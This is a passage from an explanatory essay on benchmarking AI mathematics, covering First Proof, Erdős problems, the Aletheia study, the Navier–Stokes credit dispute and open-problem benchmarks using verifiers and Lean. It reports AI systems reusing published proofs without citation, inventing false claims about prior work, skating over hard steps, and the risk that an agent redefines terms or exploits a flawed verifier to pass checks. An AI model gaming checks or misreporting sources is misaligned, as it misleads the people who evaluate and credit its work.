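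The organisers then tried several models on each candidate problem for up to 30 minutes. They dropped two candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. None of the models solved any of the ten remaining problems.

Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and the other three were *harnesses*, programs that call publicly available models many times and combine the results. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no human help. One system lost a submission to a technical fault, leaving 39 to grade.

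Thirty specialists refereed the 39 proofs without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three referees read each proof and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. Either of the top two ratings counted as a pass. An error was minor if the referee was so confident a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction.

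According to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one of four systems, and the best single system solved six or seven. Two more problems received a proof that needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the last.

| System | Developers | Total cost | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
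| ProofCouncil | ETH Zürich and Aarhus | $3,186 for nine problems | $36–951 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | $4,799 | $189–757 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | $117 | $8–16 |
| Momus | Princeton | About $1,014 | $61–198 |

Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve a model's mathematics, but at substantial cost. Momus is a poor test of this because at least four of its calls showed signs of a fault that corrupted the run.

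### Which problems the systems solved

The contributors' difficulty estimates can be used to test whether human solving time predicts what AI can do, an idea Alexander Wei used after the 2025 Olympiad. Problem 5 was to determine whether a heat equation with random noise and an abrupt push wherever the temperature is zero can have more than one long-run equilibrium. Its three contributors needed four to five weeks. One system solved it with a different approach that impressed the referees. Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, is about how maps between four-dimensional boxes stretch areas. Guth spent about a third of his working time on it for two weeks. It was the only problem on which no system made progress, and the four attempts cost $1,248 in total.

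Closeness to published work seems to have mattered more than how long a human would need to solve the problem. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band. For First Proof, Schwartz restated the result for maps that squeeze and stretch triangles, so that no theorem from the paper applied directly. Schwartz estimated that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years. Three systems solved it, all by translating the published proof. One followed the paper almost line by line in places and reused its labels B, T, D and H, without citing it.

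Referees found missing or wrong citations in submissions from all four systems. The organisers had told them not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for this, so some of the proofs they passed would have failed peer review at a journal. The referees also noticed that many proofs covered routine steps in great detail but hurried past the hardest step, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the claim.

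Several problems in First Proof do not reveal which answer is correct, so solvers lack one of the advantages of an Olympiad contestant. Problem 1 is whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. It does, but Momus tried to prove that it doesn't. The contributors to Problem 7 had made a similar mistake. They spent two or three hours trying to prove that a space they had defined had a certain property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

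Problem 3 is partly open. It asks for which probabilities *p* a weighted sum of random zeros and ones, with weights adding up to 1, reaches its average with probability at least *p*. The contributors suspect that this holds for every *p* up to 1/3, but had proved it only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a connection with a known conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection, but proved the inequality for every *p* of the form 1/*k* and for every *p* of the form 2/*k* with *k* at least 6. The second family appears to be new. The referees passed ProofCouncil's answer.

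### The third round

The results of the third round came out on 14 October 2026. It tested five systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to twelve pages. Referees scored each proof from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. A bad proof can score lower than no proof, which discourages submissions that waste referees' time. Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil passed nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize, an open-weight system, none.

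Jiang and colleagues warn against combining the rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed between rounds. Ten problems are also too few to detect small differences in performance. A system that passes seven out of ten could have a true success rate on such problems between about 35 and 93 per cent.

### Skill and selection

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complains that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability comes from uncontrolled conditions, with only successes announced, but he makes an exception for First Proof. Its results show that by mid-2026 publicly available models could write correct proofs several pages long in many fields, without human help, in a day or less and for tens to hundreds of dollars each. This answers part of Emily Riehl's objection that chatbots' arguments went subtly wrong at the edge of current research.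 It does less to address Daniel Litt's worry about long arguments, since no human proof in the second round was longer than eight pages.

The organisers screened out any problem that a model could solve in half an hour, so seven out of ten probably understates how often AI could prove a typical short lemma. But each contributor had already solved the problem they submitted. Adamczewski and Bloom count this as a strength, because it guarantees that every problem is solvable and of known difficulty. It also means that the score, like a contest score, gives no information about *r*, the share within reach, for open problems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved only 3 per cent.

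The contributors had also done part of the research before any AI system saw the problem. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed Problem 7, says its novelty lies in the definition of the space, which the systems were given in the question. Guth's proposition was the first of three new steps in an unpublished paper, and somebody had to see that it was the right step to try. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

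Contributors also don't submit problems they failed to solve. If a mathematician tries to prove thirty possible lemmas in a year and succeeds with ten, First Proof can draw only on those ten. A system that solves seven of them may be able to settle most of the other twenty, or none.

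## Problems listed as open that had already been solved

The contributors to First Proof knew their problems had solutions because they had found the solutions themselves. It is hard to be sure that a problem listed as open is unsolved, because somebody may have published a solution that the list's maintainers have never seen. An AI system that "solves" such a problem has done something closer to passing an exam, or looking up the answer, than to doing research.

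### The Erdős problems website

Paul Erdős left his conjectures scattered through more than 1,500 papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a public database of them, a website that dates from 2023 or early 2024. Each problem has a number, a label such as "open" or "solved", and a discussion thread. Bloom also labels some open problems as ones that no finite computation could settle. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open, according to Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*.

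The solutions, like the problems, are scattered across the literature. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent some time on Problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He later found that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", does not identify the problem.

Sawhney and Sellke explain that "open" on the site means, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one, so a problem listed as open may already have been solved.

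### The ten problems of October 2025

Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham that has about 700 citations. Checking which of the citing papers deal with the problem would take a person a very long time. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro found the existing solution on its first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's page.

Sawhney and Sellke then ran GPT-5 on every problem listed as open. They gave it a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution even though the problem was labeled open. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and substantial partial results on about ten more.

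Some of these solutions were hard to recognise, and a keyword search would probably have missed them. The paper that settles Problem 515 proves a more general theorem in different terms and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to Problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

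Mark Sellke announced the ten results on social media and described the problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems that had been open for decades. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" meant only that Bloom was unaware of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the claim embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had shared it apologised.

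The ten results in Weil's post were evidence of AI's skill at searching for existing solutions. A forecaster who believed the post would have concluded that AI had solved ten open problems three months after reaching gold level at the Olympiad. The same project also produced one small piece of new mathematics, an idea that settled Problem 848 when combined with suggestions from visitors to the site.

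### The Aletheia study

Two months later, Google DeepMind tried to solve the listed problems and recorded its failures as well as its successes. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ran the research agent Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary prose, and one of its components checks them, also in prose. After this check, 212 answers remained as possibly correct.

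Mathematicians on the team, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed the 212 answers to 27 serious candidates. Specialists then examined these and asked outside experts about any proof that was correct but might not be new.

Of the 212 answers, 12 were too ambiguous to grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask, and five of those appear to be new, though some summaries of the study say four. The team had earlier counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they searched the literature and showed the solutions privately to other experts. Feng and colleagues describe this checking as the longest and hardest part of the work.

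### Correct answers to the wrong question

The other 50 technically correct answers were valid proofs of something Erdős had not asked. Most of the confusion came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, can mean two ways of combining functions on the whole numbers. To find the value at 6, additive convolution uses pairs that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. Bloom's site explains which conventions it follows, but Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia that explanation. In other cases the site, or Erdős, had omitted a condition, which often made the problem trivial.

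Problem 75 was harder to diagnose. It asks for an infinite network that needs uncountably many colours if linked points must have different colours, but whose finite parts all contain large groups of points with no links between them. Aletheia correctly answered the question as listed, using a theorem from 2020. Outside experts then told the team that the listed version lacked an intended condition on the number of points in the network. Bloom's site had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had left the condition out.

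### Four kinds of success

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 remaining answers into four categories.

Only Problems 652 and 1051 had an *autonomous resolution*, which is the first known solution to a whole problem, found without human help. Problem 1051 concerns sequences of whole numbers that grow at least about as fast as repeated squaring, such as 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The problem is to determine whether the sum of the reciprocals of the products of neighboring terms must be irrational. For this sequence, the sum begins 1/64 + 1/4,096.

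Aletheia proved that the sum must be irrational. If it were a fraction *p*/*q*, then multiplying the part left after the first two terms by *q* and by the first three numbers in the sequence would cancel all the denominators and give a positive whole number. But that part is about 1/2²⁴ and the three numbers multiply to 2¹⁴, so the result is about *q*/2¹⁰. Repeating this further along the sequence gives ever smaller results, which eventually fall below 1 whatever *q* is. No positive whole number is smaller than 1, so the sum cannot be a fraction.

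Feng and colleagues tentatively call this an early example of an AI system solving a "slightly non-trivial" open Erdős problem on its own. Aletheia's solution to Problem 652 was less impressive because it follows immediately from a published theorem, which Aletheia misquoted.

A *partial solution* answers one part of a problem. Problem 654 is whether, among *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample. It puts half the points on a horizontal axis, at distances 2ʲ to the left and right of the centre, and half on a vertical axis, at distances 3ᵏ above and below it. From any point on one axis, the points on the other form pairs at equal distances, so those *n*/2 points supply only *n*/4 distances. No point therefore has more than about 3*n*/4 different distances to the others. Erdős also posed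 a version in which no three points may lie on a line, which rules out this arrangement, and Aletheia answered that version incorrectly.

An *independent rediscovery* is a correct solution that somebody later finds in the literature. After Aletheia solved Problem 659, which is also about distances between points, the team found essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post by the mathematician Adam Sheffer.

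A *literature identification* is a reference to an existing solution. In Problem 705, points in the plane are linked if they are exactly distance 1 apart. The question is whether three colours are always enough to give linked points different colours when the network has no short loops. Aletheia identified a proof by Paul O'Donnell, from around 2000, that they are not.

Two problems fell into the first category, three each into the second and third, and five into the last. The team's experts thought that none of the five new results, full or partial, would justify a research paper, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

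### Problem 397 and three premature announcements

Problem 397 is the most instructive rediscovery. The *central binomial coefficient* of *m* is the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. The first four are 2, 6, 20 and 70. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of some of these numbers to equal a product of others.

Aletheia showed that infinitely many pairs of disjoint sets of central binomial coefficients, C(2*n*, *n*), have the same product. For every integer *k* ≥ 3, the coefficients for *n* = *k*, 2*k* − 2 and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 2 have the same product as those for *n* = *k* − 1, 2*k* and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 1. When *k* is 3, the two sets of *n* are 3, 4, 50 and 2, 6, 49. Starting from the second set, replacing 2 with 3 multiplies the product by 20/6 = 10/3, and replacing 6 with 4 multiplies it by 70/924 = 5/66. Together these changes multiply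 it by 25/99. Replacing 49 with 50 multiplies it by 99/25, so the two products are equal.

GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's system Aristotle, later found the same solution. People then noticed that the problem was essentially a question from China's 2012 Olympiad team selection test. One online forum commenter had called it "too easy".

The question had been on that forum since 2012, so the solution could have been in the models' training data. If it was, the success may not even show that the models can solve an Olympiad problem without being told that it has a solution.

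Erdős Problem 333 asks whether, for every sparse set of whole numbers, there is a much sparser set whose pairwise sums cover it. Social media users briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro's answer as the first fully AI-generated solution to an Erdős problem. A member of the DeepMind team then pointed out that Aletheia had already traced the answer to an earlier theorem. Erdős and Donald Newman had published that theorem in 1977, three years before Erdős published the question.

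AI-assisted work on Problems 281 and 1026 was also announced as new before people found that it repeated published results. Feng and colleagues report this, yet their table of problems that AI has resolved autonomously still includes Problem 281, so even a careful count can contain an outdated label.

### Why easy results turn up twice

AI solutions to Erdős problems often turn out to be already in print, which rarely happens with results that human mathematicians announce. Feng and colleagues think this is because the solutions are very simple, so a person who found one might not think it worth publishing, or might mention it in passing. In 1981 Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answered Problem 1089, about distances between points in many dimensions, in a remark, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. In 1947 Marshall Hall published an example that disproves the conjecture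 in Problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it. Results like these are hard to find because nobody labelled them as solutions.

An AI system's successes are also a biased sample of the list, because the problems it can solve tend to be the easy ones, which somebody is likely to have solved already. In the Aletheia study, the eight problems that turned out to have published solutions were about 1 per cent of the 700 but 8 of the 13 successes. Five of the 13 were solutions that Aletheia found in the literature. It worked out the other eight answers itself, and three of those (38 per cent) were already in print.

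A larger collection gives a similar proportion. Terence Tao set up a wiki to track AI work on the Erdős problems, and Jiang and colleagues counted its entries up to 30 June 2026. For 81 problems, the wiki recorded AI work with little human involvement and no comparable literature known beforehand. People later found comparable literature for 24 of them, or 30 per cent. These figures are rough, because the wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified solutions and some problems appear in more than one category. The share can also rise as people find more old papers.

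### Subconscious plagiarism

A language model may reproduce an argument from its training data without citing the source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". This deprives the original author of credit, and when the problem is believed to be open, it is also a form of contamination.

Feng and colleagues checked for subconscious plagiarism by reading the logs of Aletheia's reasoning on the three rediscovered problems, and found no sign that it had taken a solution directly from the literature. But the logs only cover the model's work on each problem, so they can't show whether it had read the solution, or a paraphrase of it, during training. The log for Problem 1089 never shows Aletheia opening the Bannais' 1981 paper, but mentions that paper's sequel many times. Feng and colleagues think subconscious plagiarism is very likely in this case, even though the solution meets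 their definition of an independent rediscovery.

Lean cannot show whether a problem had already been solved, because a copied proof passes its checks just as an original one does. Lean has no record of who first proved a theorem, and Mathlib contains only a small part of the published literature. A correct formal proof of any of the 50 misread problems would also pass Lean's checks.

### Checking whether a result is new

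Language models, which caused the trouble in October 2025, are also the best tool for finding old solutions, because they can search for a statement by its meaning and find papers that express the same idea in different words. After GPT-5 found the ten solutions, Bloom, Tao and others began to post reports of failed searches on the website. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that a problem probably has no published solution.

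A failed literature search is better evidence that a solution is new if such searches usually find the solutions that exist. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems in October, and the Aletheia study led to eight more in December. If those eight were all on the list in October, GPT-5 had found at most 10 of 18, or 56 per cent. Suppose that 30 per cent of apparently new AI solutions are already in print, roughly the proportion on Tao's wiki. If one further independent search with a 56 per cent success rate finds nothing, the chance that a solution is already in print falls from 30 per cent to 16. Several searches by different models would lower it further, but they may all miss the same obscure remark.

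People still need to read whatever a search finds. In another experiment from the same collection as Sawhney and Sellke's work, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes. GPT-5 generated a reply with two false claims, that one of them had already asked the question on a website and that he had received an answer. An invented reference like this could make a new result look already known.

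Specialists can recognise results that a search would miss. Their comments helped reduce Aletheia's count from nine to five, so it makes sense to consult them before announcing a result. Researchers can also limit a test to problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends, as Yao and colleagues did in one of their comparisons. This guards against the model recalling the recent solution, but not an older one that nobody has noticed.

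### How mislabelled problems inflate the success rate

The Aletheia study gives very different success rates depending on what counts as a success.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's own checker accepts the answer | 212 | 30.3% |
| The answer is technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| It also answers the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| It also appears to be new | 5 | 0.7% |
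| It also settles the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

Someone who checked only whether the proofs were valid would have reported 63 solved problems, nearly 13 times the number of new results. Jiang and colleagues warn that even 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proving open problems, because the 13 include both new proofs and references to old ones, and nobody has confirmed that all the other problems on the list are open.

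Mislabelled problems distort the number of successes far more than the number of attempts. Removing the eight problems with known solutions from the 700 leaves the rate of new results at 0.7 per cent, but counting them as new solutions would raise it to 1.9 per cent. The error is likely to be worst for weaker systems, since they can solve only the easiest problems on the list.

The same caution applies to the website's totals. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 576 resolved problems out of 1,221 on 17 October 2026, or 47.2 per cent, up from 35.5 per cent in the first snapshot. Some of this increase came from AI proofs, but it also includes work by people, rediscovered old papers, and problems that were already solved when they were added to the site. The increase therefore does not measure how fast AI is solving open problems.

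### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The dispute over the largest results of 2026 was about how much of the work people had already done. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing this approach. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on their work, as did a closely related result that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced twelve hours earlier.

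Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked together privately for about a year, without official backing from either employer, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). They used Claude, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and other models. By 15 August they had shown that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down under a smooth force.

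Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had chosen its line of attack after learning about theirs, and whether their private Codex sessions had played a part. He found OpenAI's choice suspicious because hardly anyone else was trying to break the equations with an outside force. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had wanted Alpöge removed as an author of a possible joint paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. The Pioneer notes that the participants' accounts of these private conversations differ.

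OpenAI gives its account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company started work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and tried its new model on all the still-open prize problems. It gave groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, with and without an outside force. The agents first solved the Euler problem without a force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved, and OpenAI then moved its other agents to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and it acknowledges that the pair solved the Euler problem with a force first.

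OpenAI is less definite about training data. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Smithsonian magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a firmer statement that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. That statement doesn't cover most of the year the two mathematicians spent on the project.

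Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Euler proof uses a different method from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar one. The similarity is weak evidence of copying. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so both teams could have taken the method from that work.

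The rumour gave OpenAI some reason to believe, as an Olympiad contestant can, that a solution was within reach. It was partly wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes, but it led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on computing for problems that it might otherwise have left for later. The four days between the rumour and the proof are therefore weak evidence of how long AI would have taken without the earlier human work.

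The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, said on 11 September that the problem was "apparently" settled and that it would take its time assigning credit, according to Jiang and colleagues. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. Also on 11 September, 25 Fields medallists signed a statement saying that rivalry between AI companies could harm mathematics, according to The Pioneer.

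### Credit for the Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists and mathematicians a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The committee spent several weeks comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

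They also found that the earlier work the construction relies on is "not properly credited". They did not accuse OpenAI of copying in their statement of 25 November, and the finding does not affect the proof's correctness. But someone who reads only the proof could credit the AI system with ideas that came from people.

When OpenAI released a collection called "Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science", it wrote that attribution should be honest and that AI's part in research raises questions "that cannot be answered by a technology company alone", according to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. Mathematicians disagree about who should get credit, and some think an AI system should be named as the author of a valid proof it generated, at least under certain circumstances.

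Even when everyone knows which paper a proof builds on, it can be hard to say where the other ideas came from. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an OpenAI proof that starts where one of Yuen's own papers stopped. Yuen thought that specialists in other fields, collectively, probably knew the techniques used in the new steps. The explanation OpenAI published with the proof includes a leap of intuition at the decisive step, and Yuen could not tell from it why anyone would have thought to try that approach.

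## Benchmarks made of open problems

When an AI company announces that a model has resolved an open problem, readers usually can't tell how many other problems the model failed on, what the attempts cost, or how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems, so it is unclear which model was the first capable of resolving a given problem. A benchmark made of open problems supplies this information because its makers fix the problems and the budget in advance and count the failures.

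The main difficulty is grading, because nobody knows the answers to open problems, whereas olympiad juries and the setters of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–4 know the answers to theirs. Benchmark makers have gotten around this by requiring either an object that a program can check or a proof in Lean.

### Objects that a program can check

Some mathematical objects are very hard to find but easy to check. A *Hadamard matrix*, for example, is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. The rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − + form one of size 4. Mathematicians conjecture that such a grid exists for every multiple of 4, and until August 2026, 668 was the smallest multiple for which nobody had found one. There are 2 to the power 446,224 ways to fill a grid of that size, far too many to try. But a program can check a proposed grid by comparing 222,778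 pairs of rows.

This was one of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI released as a pilot with 14 problems in early 2026. Each problem has its own verifier. When mathematicians want a construction that works for every whole number, the solver submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Passing is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

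HorizonMath, a similar benchmark of 101 problems, includes many that require an exact formula for a number. Its verifier accepts a formula whose value matches the number to high precision. A solver could pass this test by copying the digits into the formula, so a language model also screens the answers for such tricks. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, HorizonMath describes the formulas it accepts as "best regarded as conjectures until proven".

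Most open problems do not fit this format, because they require a proof of a general statement. Dan Romik, a mathematician on the editorial board of Open Problems, points out in a commentary published by Epoch AI that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would suit a verifier but a proof would not. Alpöge's proof of November 2026 would therefore have scored nothing on such a benchmark.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Epoch AI tests them on variants of each problem that mathematicians have already solved, but in July 2026 it removed two problems because their verifiers would not reliably recognise a correct solution. Daniel Litt, who is on the editorial board, expects that some verifiers may accept incorrect solutions, either because they test for something weaker than the problem requires or because they have a flaw that a model can exploit, so people will still need to review the solutions.

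### Conjectures in Lean

Lean suits general statements. FrontierMath Erdős can fairly include a conjecture that turns out to be false, because a proof of its negation also earns credit. A verifier that checks proposed objects, however, cannot confirm that no valid object exists.

Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, checks the submissions. The AI agent works in a sealed environment without internet access and can send out only the text of its proof. Comparator then compiles the proof elsewhere and confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on match a trusted copy. Without this step, an agent could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true. Comparator also rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel.

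Comparator cannot check whether the trusted copy says what Erdős meant. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 formal statements from Formal Conjectures, a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind, and had AI write the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may remain and says that Epoch was seeking more expert review. The same uncertainty applied to the papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

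Requiring Lean proofs is also more likely than using a verifier to deny credit for good mathematics, because a solver may find a correct argument and fail to formalize it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. According to Epoch AI, the argument took 18 pages of prose, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relies on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library and had to be built from first principles. The benchmark also gives no credit for partial progress, such as a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, which mathematicians would often accept as a satisfactory final answer.

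Epoch AI did not use Lean for its Open Problems benchmark because it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalization, and to include subjects that Lean's library does not yet cover.

### Early tests in Lean

George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a formal proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements then in Formal Conjectures. It resolved nine, or 2.5 per cent. The number of problems solved was smaller, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Adamczewski and Bloom trace the nine statements to seven problems and count four of those as unambiguously resolved. On Problem 138, for example, the agent proved only a variant, and the main question stayed open. The answer to Problem 741 depends on the definition of "density". The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version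 is still open.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also automatically translated conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean. The OEIS Open benchmark uses 492 of these conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the conjectures' mathematical significance as uncertain, so a high score would be hard to interpret. Neither this benchmark nor the Tsoukalas search began with a judgement about which problems matter.

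### Four tiers of significance

The editorial board of FrontierMath: Open Problems (Bloom, Litt and Romik) places each problem in one of four tiers. The examples in the table come from the pilot.

| Tier | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least 10 years old; two or more independent teams have tried it | A lower bound for certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy to solve such problems routinely | A family of surfaces with any number of singular points |
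| Major Advance | A typical number theorist, say, would want to understand the outline | A polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know | An algorithm to tell whether letting a rope pass through itself once can undo a given knot |

The mathematicians who contributed the pilot problems also estimated how hard they were. Their estimates of how many people had seriously tried each problem ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. They guessed that the best-qualified mathematician would have to work full time for between 1–4 weeks and 3–10 years, depending on the problem, to have an even chance of solving it. Many contributors said these guesses might be no better than noise, but even the shortest is far longer than 100 minutes, the longest solving time on Alexander Wei's scale.

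Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the pilot problems and on easier variants with known solutions. The models could generally solve the variants. On the open versions, they often tried numerical optimisation where a conceptual idea seemed necessary, or recognised the problem as open and gave up. This comparison usefully keeps the subject matter the same, though the open versions are also harder.

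The first success came in March 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from Will Brian. Brian had stated it as a conjecture with Paul Larson in 2019 and had failed several times to prove it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could then also solve it, at least some of the time. Models from three companies had therefore reached this level at about the same time, and the first solution depended partly on who happened to try.

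*The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI had solved three problems by 31 July, when Epoch AI expanded the benchmark to 50. Two more solutions followed in August. A team of three people and Claude found a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, which Epoch AI provisionally credited to AI. Huang and colleagues, who also worked with AI, solved the M23 problem, which the pilot had rated a Major Advance. A verifier can confirm that a polynomial has the right symmetries, but it can't determine who had the idea. One of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning, and Epoch AI credited the solution to people. In September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people probably would not have solved without AI.

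### A changing list

Epoch AI wanted Open Problems to provide a denominator for AI's successes, with tiers that settled in advance how much each success would count. But the list keeps changing. In March 2026 Epoch AI removed a problem that already had an AI-generated solution, because no solution could have been worth publishing. In July it removed Brian's problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. Both decisions may have been right. However, an easy solution is a reason to think a problem was minor, so if Epoch AI keeps removing problems on these grounds, the successes that remain will be those that still look impressive afterwards.

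Removing unsolved problems raises the share solved, even if no AI system has improved. Epoch AI removed two problems with faulty verifiers, including the knot algorithm, the pilot's example of a Breakthrough. In September it removed another, about a quantity in algebra called a Littlewood–Richardson coefficient, because it was no longer confident that any counterexample was small enough for the verifier. That left 49 problems.

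Epoch AI reports no percentage scores for individual systems, because it retires a problem once somebody solves it. It runs each new model four times on every problem, with a limit of a million tokens per run, but people outside Epoch AI have no such limits. The three solutions out of 50 in July therefore combine everyone's efforts, on unknown budgets, and are not a success rate for any one model.

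### The smooth Poincaré conjecture

Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of these problems have no solution in the required form. This estimate combines very rough guesses about each problem. For the pilot, Epoch AI aimed for problems that contributors thought at least 80 per cent likely to be solvable, but many contributors were very unsure when they chose a figure between 50 and 80 per cent.

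One item on the list amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that any four-dimensional space with certain basic properties of the sphere can be matched to the sphere by stretching and bending. The smooth conjecture says that the match can also be made without creases in either direction. A counterexample, called an *exotic* sphere, would match the ordinary sphere only with creases.

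Epoch AI included the item because the conjecture was important and mathematicians had no consensus about it. If the conjecture were true, no exotic sphere would exist and every attempt would fail, but the verifier could not show why. Suppose that in July someone put the chance that a suitable example existed at 50 per cent, and the chance that a model would find an existing example at 10 per cent per run. Four failed runs would lower the first estimate only to 40 per cent.

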